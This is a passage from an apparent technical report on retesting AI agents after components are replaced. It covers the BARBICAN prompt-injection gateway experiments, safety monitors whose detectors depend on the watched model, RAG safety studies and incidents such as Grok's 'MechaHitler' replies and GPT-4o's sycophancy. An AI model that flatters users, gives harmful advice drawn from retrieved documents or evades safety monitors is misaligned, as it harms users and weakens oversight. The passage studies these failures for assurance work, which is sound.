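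This can apply even to unedited code. *Testing Object-Oriented Software*, a set of lecture slides from Politehnica University of Timișoara, gives the example of a function m that calls a function n. If a new class inherits m unchanged but has its own version of n, m needs new tests. Likewise, the refund agent's language model needs new tests when the shop replaces the retriever, even if the model itself is unchanged.

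The axioms help less in deciding how much to test a language model. A neural network runs nearly the same code for every input, so a handful of requests could satisfy branch adequacy and show almost nothing about its behaviour. The shop can still act on the warning about interactions by testing the complete agent on requests that involve the new component.

### The same component in new conditions

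A component with an excellent record can also fail because conditions have changed. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, which measured the rocket's motion, in Ariane 5 because it had worked well. On Ariane 5's first flight, in June 1996, the rocket gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 had. A number in the reused software grew too large for the space allotted to it, and the unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had already failed for the same reason. The rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after launch.

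Littlewood and colleagues cite this case as an example of the mistaken belief that a new environment is no more demanding than the old one. The platform's record was genuine, but it came from flights on which the number stayed small. Running the software on Ariane 5's planned trajectory could have revealed the fault, whereas more Ariane 4 flights would not have. When a component moves to a new use, testers should therefore look for conditions that take some quantity outside the range seen in the old record.

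Weyuker discusses a milder example, a text formatter that secretaries use for letters. A manager hears that it is adequately tested and gives it to programmers, who rely on features that the testers barely touched. Weyuker argues that testing should cover the whole specification regardless of who is expected to use the program, because people find uses for features that were "never going to be used". If testers have covered only some uses, they should say so in the specification. The refund agent's declared operating envelope would serve this purpose.

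A replacement can change the conditions the system runs under. If the new classifier cuts the wait for a reply from ten seconds to two, more customers may use the agent and increase the load. Fraudsters may also start probing the new defence. In the earlier example, the agent failed its requirement when the share of deceptive requests rose from 2% to 5%, so the shop should compare the mix of requests before and after the change. It can do this only once the new system is running, perhaps for a small share of customers at first.

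### How much credit the old record earns

An assessor can seldom be certain of all the premises, but can ask what the old record is worth if they are only probable. Littlewood and colleagues answer this with conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method applied earlier to a clean test. Here the assessor's partial belief consists of three numbers:

- p, a failure rate that the old system probably doesn't exceed
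- α, the assessor's doubt about that
- c, the assessor's confidence that the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's

Suppose the shop is 95% sure that the old agent fails on at most 1 request in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new agent is no worse. These beliefs guarantee only 85% confidence that the new agent fails on at most 1 in 1,000, because the 5% and 10% doubts may not overlap, in which case they add up to 15%. This is the lower Fréchet bound again, 0.95 + 0.90 − 1, and it is the most confidence that this method lets the shop draw from the old record.

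For the remaining 15%, the calculation assumes a failure rate z that is high enough to do damage but low enough that the new agent could have survived its tests. After n clean tests of the new agent, its expected failure rate is at most

[(1 − c + α) · z(1 − z)ⁿ + (c − α) · p(1 − p)ⁿ] / [(1 − c + α) · (1 − z)ⁿ + (c − α) · (1 − p)ⁿ],

where z takes whatever value makes the result largest. With the shop's numbers, this gives the following limits.

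| Clean tests of the new agent | Expected failure rate, at most | Unauthorised refunds a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | about 1,500 |
| 10 | 0.68% | 68 |
| 100 | 0.16% | 16 |
| 1,000 | 0.106% | 10.6 |

Without new tests, the old agent's test record is nearly useless, because in the worst case the new agent fails on every request if it is worse than the old one. Ten tests without a failure rule this out. After 1,000 such tests, the expected failure rate is close to the requirement, although an expected rate is a weaker claim than an upper bound at 95% confidence.

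The shop's confidence that the change was an improvement affects the result mostly when there are few tests. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that 50% could serve as a cautious figure when programmers have fixed a known fault, since they are more likely to have improved the program than damaged it. At 50%, the shop would expect about 314 unauthorised refunds a day after ten clean tests, but only about 13 after 1,000.

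The limit in this example never falls below 1 in 1,000, however many tests the new agent passes, because the stated beliefs always allow for an old agent that fails at exactly that rate and a new one that is exactly as good. To claim a lower limit, the assessor has to believe something more favourable about the old system. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, 10,000 tests without a failure bring the expected failure rate down to 0.001, or to 0.000037 if the assessor is also 50% sure that the old system never fails. That belief might be reasonable for a simple reactor shutdown program, but hardly for a language model that chooses its words partly at random.

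Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is optimistic for assessors to reuse their beliefs about the old system's failure rate as their starting beliefs about the new one, even if the new system is certainly no worse. The improvement might affect only the cases in which the old system would have been very bad, and make these mediocre. A mediocre system can pass many tests, so clean results are then weaker evidence of excellence than the reused beliefs imply. With the figures from one of their examples, reusing the old beliefs gives an expected rate of about 9 failures per million requests after 100,000 clean tests, while the most pessimistic assumptions give 26.

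Salako and colleagues extend the method to confidence bounds and find that a system's earlier record sometimes doesn't reduce the new testing it needs. In their example, a company wants to be 95% confident that its self-driving car has a fatal accident at most once in 100 million miles. It is already 90% sure that the car meets a design goal a hundred times stricter. From test driving in the new city alone, it would need 75.5 million miles without a fatality. If the car has already driven safely in another city, and the company is 95% sure that the new city is no more dangerous, the earlier miles can reduce that number, possibly to zero. If the company is only 80% sure, they don't reduce it at all.

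Even at 95%, an extremely long record in the first city eventually raises the number of miles that the company needs in the second. Under the company's stated beliefs, the car could be nearly perfect in the first city and dangerous in the second, and a longer perfect record in the first city makes this more probable. An assessor who finds that absurd has to state and justify a further belief that links the two cities more closely.

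Evidence about how engineers made the change is therefore valuable, and Salako and colleagues distinguish several kinds. One kind is evidence that the new component came from a better development process. Such a process usually produces better components, but this one may be an exception. The evidence is stronger if engineers kept the old system and added an independent safety monitor, because the new system should then fail only where the old one would have failed too.

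The shop could use this by running both classifiers and blocking any message that either one flags. In the counterexample, at most 2% of attacks would succeed, no matter how the new classifier's errors overlap with the model's. However, honest customers may have more of their messages blocked. If each classifier wrongly blocks 2% of those messages, the two together block between 2% and 4%.

### Carrying over part of the argument

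When a component is replaced, a team can try to keep only the parts of the qualification that don't depend on the change. One way is to give each component an *interface contract*, which specifies the conditions its inputs will meet and the conditions its outputs must then meet. If a replacement satisfies the same contract, the tests of the other components should remain valid.

This works well for the payment server. Suppose it is guaranteed never to pay more than £100 on one request, whatever the request contains. Ordinary code enforces this cap, and it holds however the language model behaves, so the shop can keep the cap's test results when it replaces the model, the retriever or the classifier.

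Contracts for learned components are harder. Many cover only the form of the data, such as a score between 0 and 1, and the new classifier with the unsuitable threshold would satisfy such a contract. *The Retesting of Classes* makes a similar point about conventional software, using Kaiser and Perry's work to argue that code may need retesting when a class it uses changes, even if the interface stays the same.

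A contract about behaviour has to set the right limit. In the counterexample, promising to miss at most 5% of attacks doesn't protect the shop, but promising to miss at most 10% *of the attacks that the model complies with* does, because 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. This second contract holds only for a particular language model and mix of attacks, so it lapses when the shop replaces the model. The system also can't check the contract while running, because it would need to know which messages are attacks.

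Unrepeatable test results are another obstacle. INFUSE, the change-management system that Kaiser and Perry describe, lets programmers skip an old test of a module if the module still uses the same stand-ins for other parts. This relies on the test giving the same result again, so INFUSE can't skip tests automatically when results depend on the system clock or the timing of parallel processes. Results can also vary between runs when a language model samples its words, so the shop would have to carry over an estimated failure rate instead of a list of passed tests.

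Picardi and colleagues propose a broader form of partial carry-over for *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their idea comes from transfer learning, where engineers keep many layers of a neural network fixed and retrain the others. In *transfer assurance*, developers keep some parts of the safety case fixed and reassess the rest.

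Before any change, developers build monitors for the assumptions in the original safety case. If they trained a speech recogniser on adult voices, for example, they add a monitor that detects other voices. When a monitor raises an alarm, or when developers want to improve the model, people who know the system judge which parts of the safety case the change affects. They may restrict how the system is used instead of retraining it. If they retrain it, they redo the affected parts of the case and update the monitors.

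This could save the shop work on documents and data. If it retrains its classifier to cover gift cards, it has to justify the labels on the new examples, but its earlier checks of the old labels remain valid. Its analysis of what counts as an unauthorised refund may also need only a short addition.

The failure rate measured before the classifier was retrained may no longer hold. The fixed layers still compute the same intermediate values from a given message, but the retrained layers use those values differently, so the score can change for any message, including ones unrelated to gift cards. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for assuring part of an incrementally trained model. Until somebody develops one, the shop can keep its old evidence about the labels and the payment cap, but it needs new tests of how the retrained classifier and the language model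 behave together.

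## What happened when components were replaced

Evidence about replaced components comes from experiments, in which researchers change one part of a system and hold the rest fixed, and from companies' accounts of updates that went wrong. The experiments make it easier to isolate the effect of a replacement. The companies' accounts cover systems with very large numbers of users, but companies rarely report publicly on updates that cause no trouble, so we can't use these accounts to estimate how often updates fail.

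### A stronger classifier that barely changed the system

The most detailed experiment tested BARBICAN, a gateway that screens text passing between a language model and the tools it calls. It is meant to stop *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, sent 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks, through many altered versions of the gateway and recorded what every stage did with each prompt. Their research group had built BARBICAN, so they had full access to it but were also assessing their own work.

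The gateway works in stages. Fixed rules check for known signs of an attack, and a semantic stage compares the prompt's meaning with that of typical attacks. If the resulting score is borderline, the gateway sends the prompt to the *arbitrator*, a small neural classifier. The gateway is *fail-closed*, meaning it blocks any prompt still unresolved at the end. In its normal configuration, it blocked 80.7% of attacks and 4.2% of harmless prompts. The arbitrator received 7,453 of the 25,000 prompts, and 96.8% of those were attacks.

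Developers usually measure what a stage contributes by switching it off and counting the attacks that the system then misses. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared four operations that can all go by the name of such a test:

- *Deletion* switches the stage off, and the prompts it would have judged go somewhere else.
- *Substitution* leaves the stage in place but overwrites all its verdicts with the same one, either "attack" or "harmless".
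- *Repair* corrects a fault in the stage.
- *Transplant* puts a different classifier in its place.

| Change to the arbitrator | Decisions changed, out of 25,000 |
|---|---|
| Deleted, and its prompts allowed | 674 |
| Deleted, and its prompts left unresolved | 135 |
| Deleted, and its prompts treated as attacks | 12 |
| Every verdict "attack" | 12 |
| Every verdict "harmless" | 140 |
| Fault repaired | 55 |
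| Stronger classifier transplanted | 16 |

The three deletion figures differ because the gateway can handle the arbitrator's 7,453 prompts in three ways once the arbitrator is switched off. If the gateway allows them, a later check still blocks 6,767 and lets 686 through. The normal gateway already let 12 of these through, so 674 decisions change, and all but one are newly missed attacks. If the gateway leaves the prompts unresolved, the fail-closed rule blocks most of them. If it uses its built-in fallback for an unavailable arbitrator, it treats every prompt as an attack, and the only decisions that change are those on the 12 prompts the arbitrator used to release. Reporting only the 674 would credit the arbitrator with detections that came mostly from the fail-closed rule.

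Replacing the arbitrator changed only the verdicts, not the gateway's release rule. Even when every verdict was "harmless", the gateway released only 152 prompts, all of them attacks. A prompt with a harmless verdict must also meet strict conditions that stop a neural classifier from clearing a threat by itself. In the normal run, the arbitrator returned "harmless" 1,342 times, and the gateway still blocked 1,330 of those prompts.

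Replacing the arbitrator can change decisions only on prompts that a "harmless" verdict can release. The most a better arbitrator can gain over one that always returns "attack" is the number of those prompts that are actually harmless. For BARBICAN, a "harmless" verdict can release 152 prompts, and none of them is actually harmless, so on this benchmark a perfect classifier would do no better than always returning "attack". These limits assume that the release conditions ignore the arbitrator's confidence and that the result for one prompt doesn't affect the next.

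The arbitrator's tokenizer, the program that splits text into the units a model reads, had a wrong setting that inserted markers for unknown text between words, so that an input of 29 units grew to 51. Correcting this raised the arbitrator's AUC from 0.392 to 0.855. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the gateway as a whole got slightly worse, blocking 80.3% of attacks instead of 80.7%. The repaired arbitrator returned "harmless" twice as often, and since nearly all the prompts it received were attacks, 93% of those verdicts were wrong. The gateway released 53 attacks, up from 12.

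Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then replaced the arbitrator with Prompt Guard 2, a public classifier that was much better at separating the prompts in question. Its AUC on them was 0.916, compared with 0.368 for the original arbitrator. It correctly recognised 202 harmless prompts, but the gateway released none of them. Only 16 decisions changed, few enough to be chance. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise the classifier as a large improvement even though an operator who installed it would hardly notice a difference.

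The same classifier had far more influence in the semantic stage, which determines what the arbitrator receives. There it changed 1,015 decisions, raised the share of blocked attacks to 81.3% and lowered the false alarm rate to 3.7%. Using it in both places gave a bad result.

| Where Prompt Guard 2 was installed | Attacks blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 80.7% | 4.2% |
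| Arbitrator | 80.7% | 4.2% |
| Semantic stage | 81.3% | 3.7% |
| Both | 75.9% | 3.7% |

Together, the two replacements blocked fewer attacks than the roughly 81.4% one would expect from testing them separately. The new semantic scores met a release condition that no prompt had met in the normal run, so 735 prompts that the new arbitrator labelled harmless went through. The finding that the arbitrator hardly matters was therefore valid only for one configuration.

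In an earlier version of the gateway, the memory of known attack patterns still contained benchmark entries, and a harmless verdict could release thousands of harmless prompts. Introducing the tokenizer fault into that version raised false alarms from 43% to 65%. After the developers cleaned the memory, correcting the same fault changed only 55 decisions. The repository no longer held the earlier versions' model files, so these reruns combined old code with the later arbitrator and don't show exactly how the gateway behaved at the time.

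### How far the BARBICAN result generalises

These results come from one system, BARBICAN, and the project's own generator wrote 20,519 of the 25,000 prompts. On independent records, the gateway blocked only 31% of attacks and 18% of harmless prompts. Prompt Guard 2 on its own blocked 78% of the attacks at a similar false-alarm rate. The 80.7% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well BARBICAN would protect anyone else.

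The arbitrator's small influence has a more general explanation, because a stage's influence depends on which prompts reach it and what its verdict can change. To check this, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş simulated a second gateway from public classifiers. Its arbitrator received a nearly even mix of attacks and harmless prompts, and a harmless verdict could release 1,231 of the harmless ones. This arbitrator made 519 more correct decisions than the better of two fixed rules, always answering "attack" or always answering "harmless". When they moved the borderline range so that attacks made up at least 97% of it, even a perfect arbitrator could improve at most 80 decisions in 3,000.

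When ProtectAI v2, another public classifier, replaced the old one in the simulated gateway, it separated the arbitrator's prompts equally well, with an AUC of 0.918 against 0.913. But it made 289 decisions worse and 178 better, because its threshold suited general traffic and not the borderline prompts it now received. The shop could miss this problem if it compared two classifiers on AUC alone, since AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

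When ProtectAI v2 replaced the classifier at the front of the gateway, the share of attacks blocked on the main benchmark rose from 91.0% to 94.5%, and false alarms fell from 11.9% to 9.6%. On the independent records, the share of attacks blocked fell from 93.8% to 63.4%, though false alarms also halved. An operator who reran only the main benchmark would have approved a replacement that missed far more of the attacks in the independent records.

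Substitution is easy enough to use routinely, and it is more informative than switching a classifier off because nobody has to decide what "off" means. The shop could rerun its tests with the safeguard classifier set to always answer "attack", then again with it set to always answer "harmless". If both runs gave the same results, the tests couldn't distinguish a good new classifier from a broken one.

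Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tried a check of this kind on deliberate faults at 42 settings of the simulated gateway. When they changed the release rule so that harmless verdicts had no effect, the check detected the fault every time. Comparing the gateway's overall performance before and after the change detected it at 20 settings, and monitoring the arbitrator's AUC never did, because the arbitrator was unchanged. Monitoring the AUC worked better for faults inside the arbitrator, such as reversed scores, so an operator would want both the check and AUC monitoring.

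### Detectors that depend on the model they watch

BARBICAN's arbitrator takes text as input, but some safeguard classifiers take *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text internally. Such a classifier can be very small because the language model has already done most of the processing. However, replacing the language model changes the classifier's inputs, even when the customers' messages and the classifier itself stay the same.

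Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this problem. They trained classifiers to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, using a balanced set of 10,000 comments. They then added increasingly large perturbations to the embeddings of the test comments without changing the classifiers. Perturbations of size 0.01 or less had little effect. Above 0.02, the AUC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, the level expected from random guessing.

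The classifiers' average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 as they failed, and 72% of the errors came with a confidence above 0.8. This happened because such a classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A total of +2 means "toxic" and a total of −2 means "harmless", both with 88% confidence. If the shift in the embedding moves the total for a toxic text from +2 to −2, the answer becomes wrong but the confidence stays the same. An operator who watched only the average confidence would probably miss the failure.

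It is harder to say how large a model update would have to be to do this. Sahoo and colleagues describe a perturbation of 0.02 as a turn of the embedding by about one degree, which seems too small for the random noise they define. Each embedding has a length of 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates has a total length of about

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6,

and that turns the embedding by roughly 31 degrees. They also tested no real update, and they acknowledge that real ones may shift embeddings differently. A small update might move them much less. A model with a different architecture might represent texts in a completely different way, or use a list of a different length, in which case the classifier wouldn't run at all and somebody would notice.

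The paper concludes that developers should retrain such classifiers with every model update. The experiment doesn't quite support a rule that strict, because some updates may be harmless. The paper also recommends checking the classifier on freshly labelled examples after each update, which is easier to justify because it would show whether retraining is necessary.

The dependence is even stronger if a model judges its own conversations, because replacing the model then replaces the detector too. Suppose the shop's old model misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 conversations and flags 80% of these, and the new one misbehaves in 200 and flags 40%. The shop sees 80 flagged conversations both before and after the replacement, although misbehaviour has doubled. It could detect the change by having both models judge the same conversations, including some that people have already labelled.

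### Safe models with safe documents

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether a model that is safe by itself stays safe when it answers from retrieved documents (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). They put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, first without documents and then with the top five English Wikipedia paragraphs from a keyword search. A separate model judged whether each answer was unsafe.

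Eight of the 11 models became markedly less safe when given documents. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of questions without documents and 9.2% with them. Its failures also spread from 7 of 16 risk categories to all 16, so a tester who had concentrated on the model's known weaknesses would have missed many of the new ones.

The obvious explanation is that Wikipedia contains some dangerous information. Two models checked the sets of retrieved paragraphs and found a harmful answer in 5.3% of them. The table gives the rate of unsafe answers for four of the models, separately for harmless and harmful sets.

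| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents were more likely than safe ones to lead to an unsafe answer, but safe documents were so much more common that they accounted for most of the unsafe answers. For Llama-3-8B, safe documents contributed 0.947 × 7.9% ≈ 7.5 percentage points to the rate of unsafe answers and unsafe documents contributed 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 1.7, so 82% of the unsafe answers came from safe documents. Removing every unsafe document from the collection would still have left the model many times less safe than it was without a retriever.

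An and colleagues read samples of these answers and found that the model sometimes turned harmless information to a harmful purpose. For example, it used a paragraph about police tracking cars by GPS to advise someone on evading pursuit. At other times it added dangerous information from its own training, although it was instructed to use only the documents. They suspect this happens because a request to summarise sources doesn't resemble the requests that developers train models to refuse, but they leave this explanation to future work. Even one document could noticeably change a model's behaviour, and more documents tended to make it worse.

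Gemma-7B seems to be an exception, but it was generally poor at using documents. It refused 22% of harmless questions in a separate test, while no other model refused more than 5%. Its apparent safety might disappear if a developer improved its ability to read documents.

Prompts that jailbroke a model without documents failed once the retriever was active, and prompts designed around particular documents could fail when the retriever returned different ones. A team that reran only its old jailbreaks after changing the retriever could therefore conclude that the system had become safer when the attacks were just outdated.

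This study added a retriever to models that had none, which is a bigger change than replacing one retriever with another. A later experiment, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), comes closer to a replacement because it varied which documents the models received. It gave five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. It supplied the documents directly, so search quality couldn't affect the results. An answer counted as unsafe if at least two of three automated judges flagged it.

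All five models gave the most unsafe answers when the documents contained the answer, and the fewest when the documents were random, so long inputs alone don't explain the loss of safety. When the documents were on topic but didn't contain the answer, three models were about as safe as they were with no documents, or safer. Phi-4 was slightly less safe, and Qwen-2.5 was clearly less safe. The 2025 finding about safe documents therefore holds for only some of the models. The newer study used different models, different documents and a stricter rule for counting an answer as unsafe, so it can't show which difference matters.

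The results also suggest that a better retriever can make a system more dangerous. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 41.3% of the harmful questions when the documents contained the answer and 4.3% when they were merely on topic. If a retriever finds the crucial document for 20% of such questions, the model answers

0.2 × 41.3% + 0.8 × 4.3% ≈ 11.7%

of them correctly. If a new retriever finds it for 60%, the figure rises to 26.5%. The new retriever would score higher on any ordinary test of search quality. These percentages measure correct answers and not harm, and the judges flagged fewer answers as unsafe than were correct, but the two measures rose and fell together.

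A model's safety without documents only roughly predicted its safety with them. Phi-4 was the safest of the five in both situations, but Qwen was the third safest without documents and the least safe when the documents contained the answer. The refund agent would face a similar danger if a new retriever brought back internal notes on how staff detect false claims, because a customer could then ask the agent which claims usually succeed.

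### A change to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users who mention it in posts on the social network X. On 7 July 2025, at about 11 pm Pacific time, xAI updated some code that prepares Grok's input, but did not change the language model itself. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update mistakenly added a set of outdated instructions to the prompt. Grok began to repeat extremist views from users' posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched it off on X after 16 hours.

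xAI then experimented with the instructions to find out which were responsible. Willison (2025) quotes the three it identified. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two told it to reflect the tone of a post in its reply, and to answer like a human and be engaging. The instructions about tone and engagement might do no harm in a conversation about gardening. In a thread full of hate speech they led Grok to join in.

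xAI's usual tests were fairly thorough, by its own account. It first tests a new language model alone, then connects it to the Grok bot and tests the complete system, including the prompt and tools, with the kinds of users found on X. That is close to testing a configured system under its operating conditions. But xAI described this as its procedure for a new version of the language model, and the July update was a change to the surrounding code. The company didn't explain whether anyone had put that update through the same tests. Its remedies included new checks before release and simulations of the threads that had provoked the worst replies.

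A much simpler check might have been enough. If engineers had compared the full text that the bot sent to the model for a few posts before and after the update, they would have seen several new lines of instructions. The refund agent's engineers could do the same after any change to the code around the model, without judging any replies.

Deleting the instructions did not undo all their effects. A week later, xAI reported a fault in its newer model, Grok 4, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme and gave undesirable answers based on it. The first failure had put those pages on the web, so a test of Grok 4 from before 8 July couldn't have included them, whatever questions the testers asked.

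### Three faults in Anthropic's serving software

A provider can also change the software that runs a model without changing the model's name or weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in this software, which made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic did not report unsafe behaviour, but the same software also produces a model's refusals.

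The first fault began on 5 August and sent some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how the system spread its load, and two days later the share of requests affected reached 16% in the worst hour. Routing was "sticky", so once a user's request went to the wrong server, their next ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted.

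When only a small share of requests is misrouted, the effect is hard to detect in an average. Suppose a model gets 10% of a 1,000-question test wrong on the right server and 30% wrong on the wrong one. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall error rate rises by 0.16 percentage points, or fewer than two extra errors. With 16% misrouted, it rises by 3.2 points. A test run entirely on correctly configured servers would miss the problem in both cases.

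On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on some of its servers. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to words that should rarely appear, so a person who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. The fault affected three models until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

An attempted repair exposed the last fault. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the serving software chooses among the most likely ones. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. But it had also been hiding a fault in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely words. That method returned completely wrong results for certain numbers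 of requests processed together and certain model configurations.

Nobody had documented that the workaround hid the second fault, so no specification would have required its replacement to hide it too. The fault was also hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. A test that sends requests one at a time might never trigger it.

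Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, has engineers try the system by hand, and releases changes to a small group first. It gives several reasons why these checks missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still answer a benchmark question correctly. The evaluations were noisy. The symptoms differed between hardware platforms, which made users' complaints seem unrelated. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and it decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

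Insisting on a fixed version of Sonnet 4 would not have protected a customer, because the version did not change. If the refund agent used a hosted model, the shop would therefore need to keep sending a few test requests through the live service even when its supplier had announced no update. Hardware changes don't always matter, however. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş moved BARBICAN to another machine, 166 of the arbitrator's verdicts reversed, but only two of the gateway's 25,000 decisions changed.

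### Combined changes in the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's case differs from the previous two because the model itself changed. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI considered this a safety concern, partly because people were using ChatGPT for personal advice. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

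The update combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback, more recent data and changes related to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Many of these changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, the measure of good answers that had limited flattery during training. One change rewarded the model for answers that people had given a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Similarly, the two transplants in BARBICAN did no harm until the developers combined them.

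OpenAI also tested the combined model before release. It ran automated tests of mathematics, programming, conversation and personality, and safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. Expert testers talked to the model, and a small number of ordinary users tried it in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with those of everyone else. The automated results were generally good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some experts said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

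None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for its models discouraged such behaviour. Comparing the old and new versions on the existing tests would therefore have shown no regression, however careful the statistics.

The A/B test was also weak because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just added to the training. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more and also do well in a test based on those ratings. The test would then miss the flattery that the training encouraged, much as a classifier and a language model can both accept the same polite lie. The shop would have the same problem if it trained its agent on customer satisfaction and then used satisfaction scores to decide whether to release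 it, since few customers complain about a refund they shouldn't have received.

OpenAI reduced the problem by changing the model's instructions on the Sunday night, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. It has since said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour problems as reasons to stop a launch, and allow a launch to be stopped on testers' judgement even when the measurements look good. A sycophancy test should catch a repeat of this fault, but testers' judgement is probably the better protection against faults that nobody has yet written a test for, as it would have been in April.

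## Deciding which test results a change invalidates

After a change to a qualified system, assessors work out which earlier results the change could have made untrue, which engineers call *impact analysis*. They record the exact system configuration that produced each result, list the components it depends on, and classify the change. They then mark each result as still valid, due for review, due for a retest, or void.

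AEC-Q100, a standard from an industry body called the Automotive Electronics Council, sets out the tests that chips for cars have to pass. *Reasoning-Supported Robustness Validation of Automotive E/E Components* (Novacek, Viehl and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard's table of stress tests to run after each kind of process change. Some entries apply only in certain cases. After rerouting a circuit, for example, a manufacturer needs the temperature cycling test only if the rerouting is at the periphery, and the power temperature cycling test only if the chip has a rated power of at least 1 watt, heats up by at least 40°C or drives inductive loads.

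One change can also lead to others. In its version of the table for one of its products, the chip maker Analog Devices notes in the row for a new wafer diameter that equipment and processes will change too, and refers readers to the rows for those changes. When a change affects the site, materials and processes together, the standard lets manufacturers select worst cases to test.

Such a table presumably depends on long experience of how each process change makes chips fail. Nobody has comparable experience with language models, and a new retriever may affect different results in different products, so the shop has to work out its own table from how its system is built.

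### Tracing dependencies in ordinary code

For ordinary code, engineers can use the program itself to work out which tests to rerun. In *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, Rothermel and Harrold (1997) compare the control flow graphs of the old and new versions. A control flow graph maps the order in which a program's instructions can run. Their method selects the old tests that run changed code. They proved that, under certain conditions, the selection includes every old test that could reveal a fault in the new version. Engineers call such a method *safe*.

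Suppose a payment server's code has one branch for refunds to a card and another for store credit, and an engineer changes the store-credit branch. If 60 of the server's 400 tests used that branch, she reruns those 60. The other 340 run the same instructions as before, so they will give the same results as long as nothing else has changed and the program uses no randomness.

The guarantee covers only existing tests. If none of the 400 tests used store credit, the method selects none of them. That is safe in the technical sense, but the engineer still has no evidence about her change and needs to write new tests.

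Rerunning only the tests that use changed code saves no work when engineers retrain a language model. A typical model uses nearly all its weights on every request, so every test would have to be rerun. Some models send each word through only part of their weights, but every word also passes through shared layers, which retraining usually changes too. Changing the system prompt causes a similar problem because the model processes the whole prompt on every request, so a new line about gift cards could affect a reply about shoes.

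The shop can still trace which *components* each test reached. If the classifier blocked 200 test messages before they reached the retriever, a new retriever can't change those results. The log doesn't show which of the remaining results the new retriever will change, so the shop has to rerun every test that reached the old one.

### Recording the configuration and its dependencies

The shop can decide which results a change invalidates only if it knows which configuration passed. Public test reports seldom give enough detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the temperature (which controls how random the model's word choices are) or the maximum length of a reply.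 Companies may keep better records internally, but a shop that rents a model usually sees only the public reports.

A version name isn't enough either, because somebody can replace a file and keep its name. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes attaching a cryptographic hash of the tested file to each safety claim. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and changing even one character gives a different code. Each claim can also list the claims it depends on. In one example, a question-answering system counts as truthful only if its data's accuracy and its retriever's performance have both passed a check. Replacing the retriever would then automatically put the truthfulness claim in doubt.

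A hash shows that a file has changed, but not whether the change matters. The shop also can't hash models that run on a supplier's servers, so it still depends on version numbers and live test requests for those.

Zhao also proposes calculating some properties of a combined system from those of its parts. If two models that vote together withstand 80% and 60% of attacks, a rule that Zhao calls conservative gives the pair the lower figure, 60%. This can be too optimistic. If the pair succeeds only when both models are right, it could withstand as few as 40% of attacks, the Fréchet lower bound, which it reaches when the two models fail on different attacks.

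### A register of evidence

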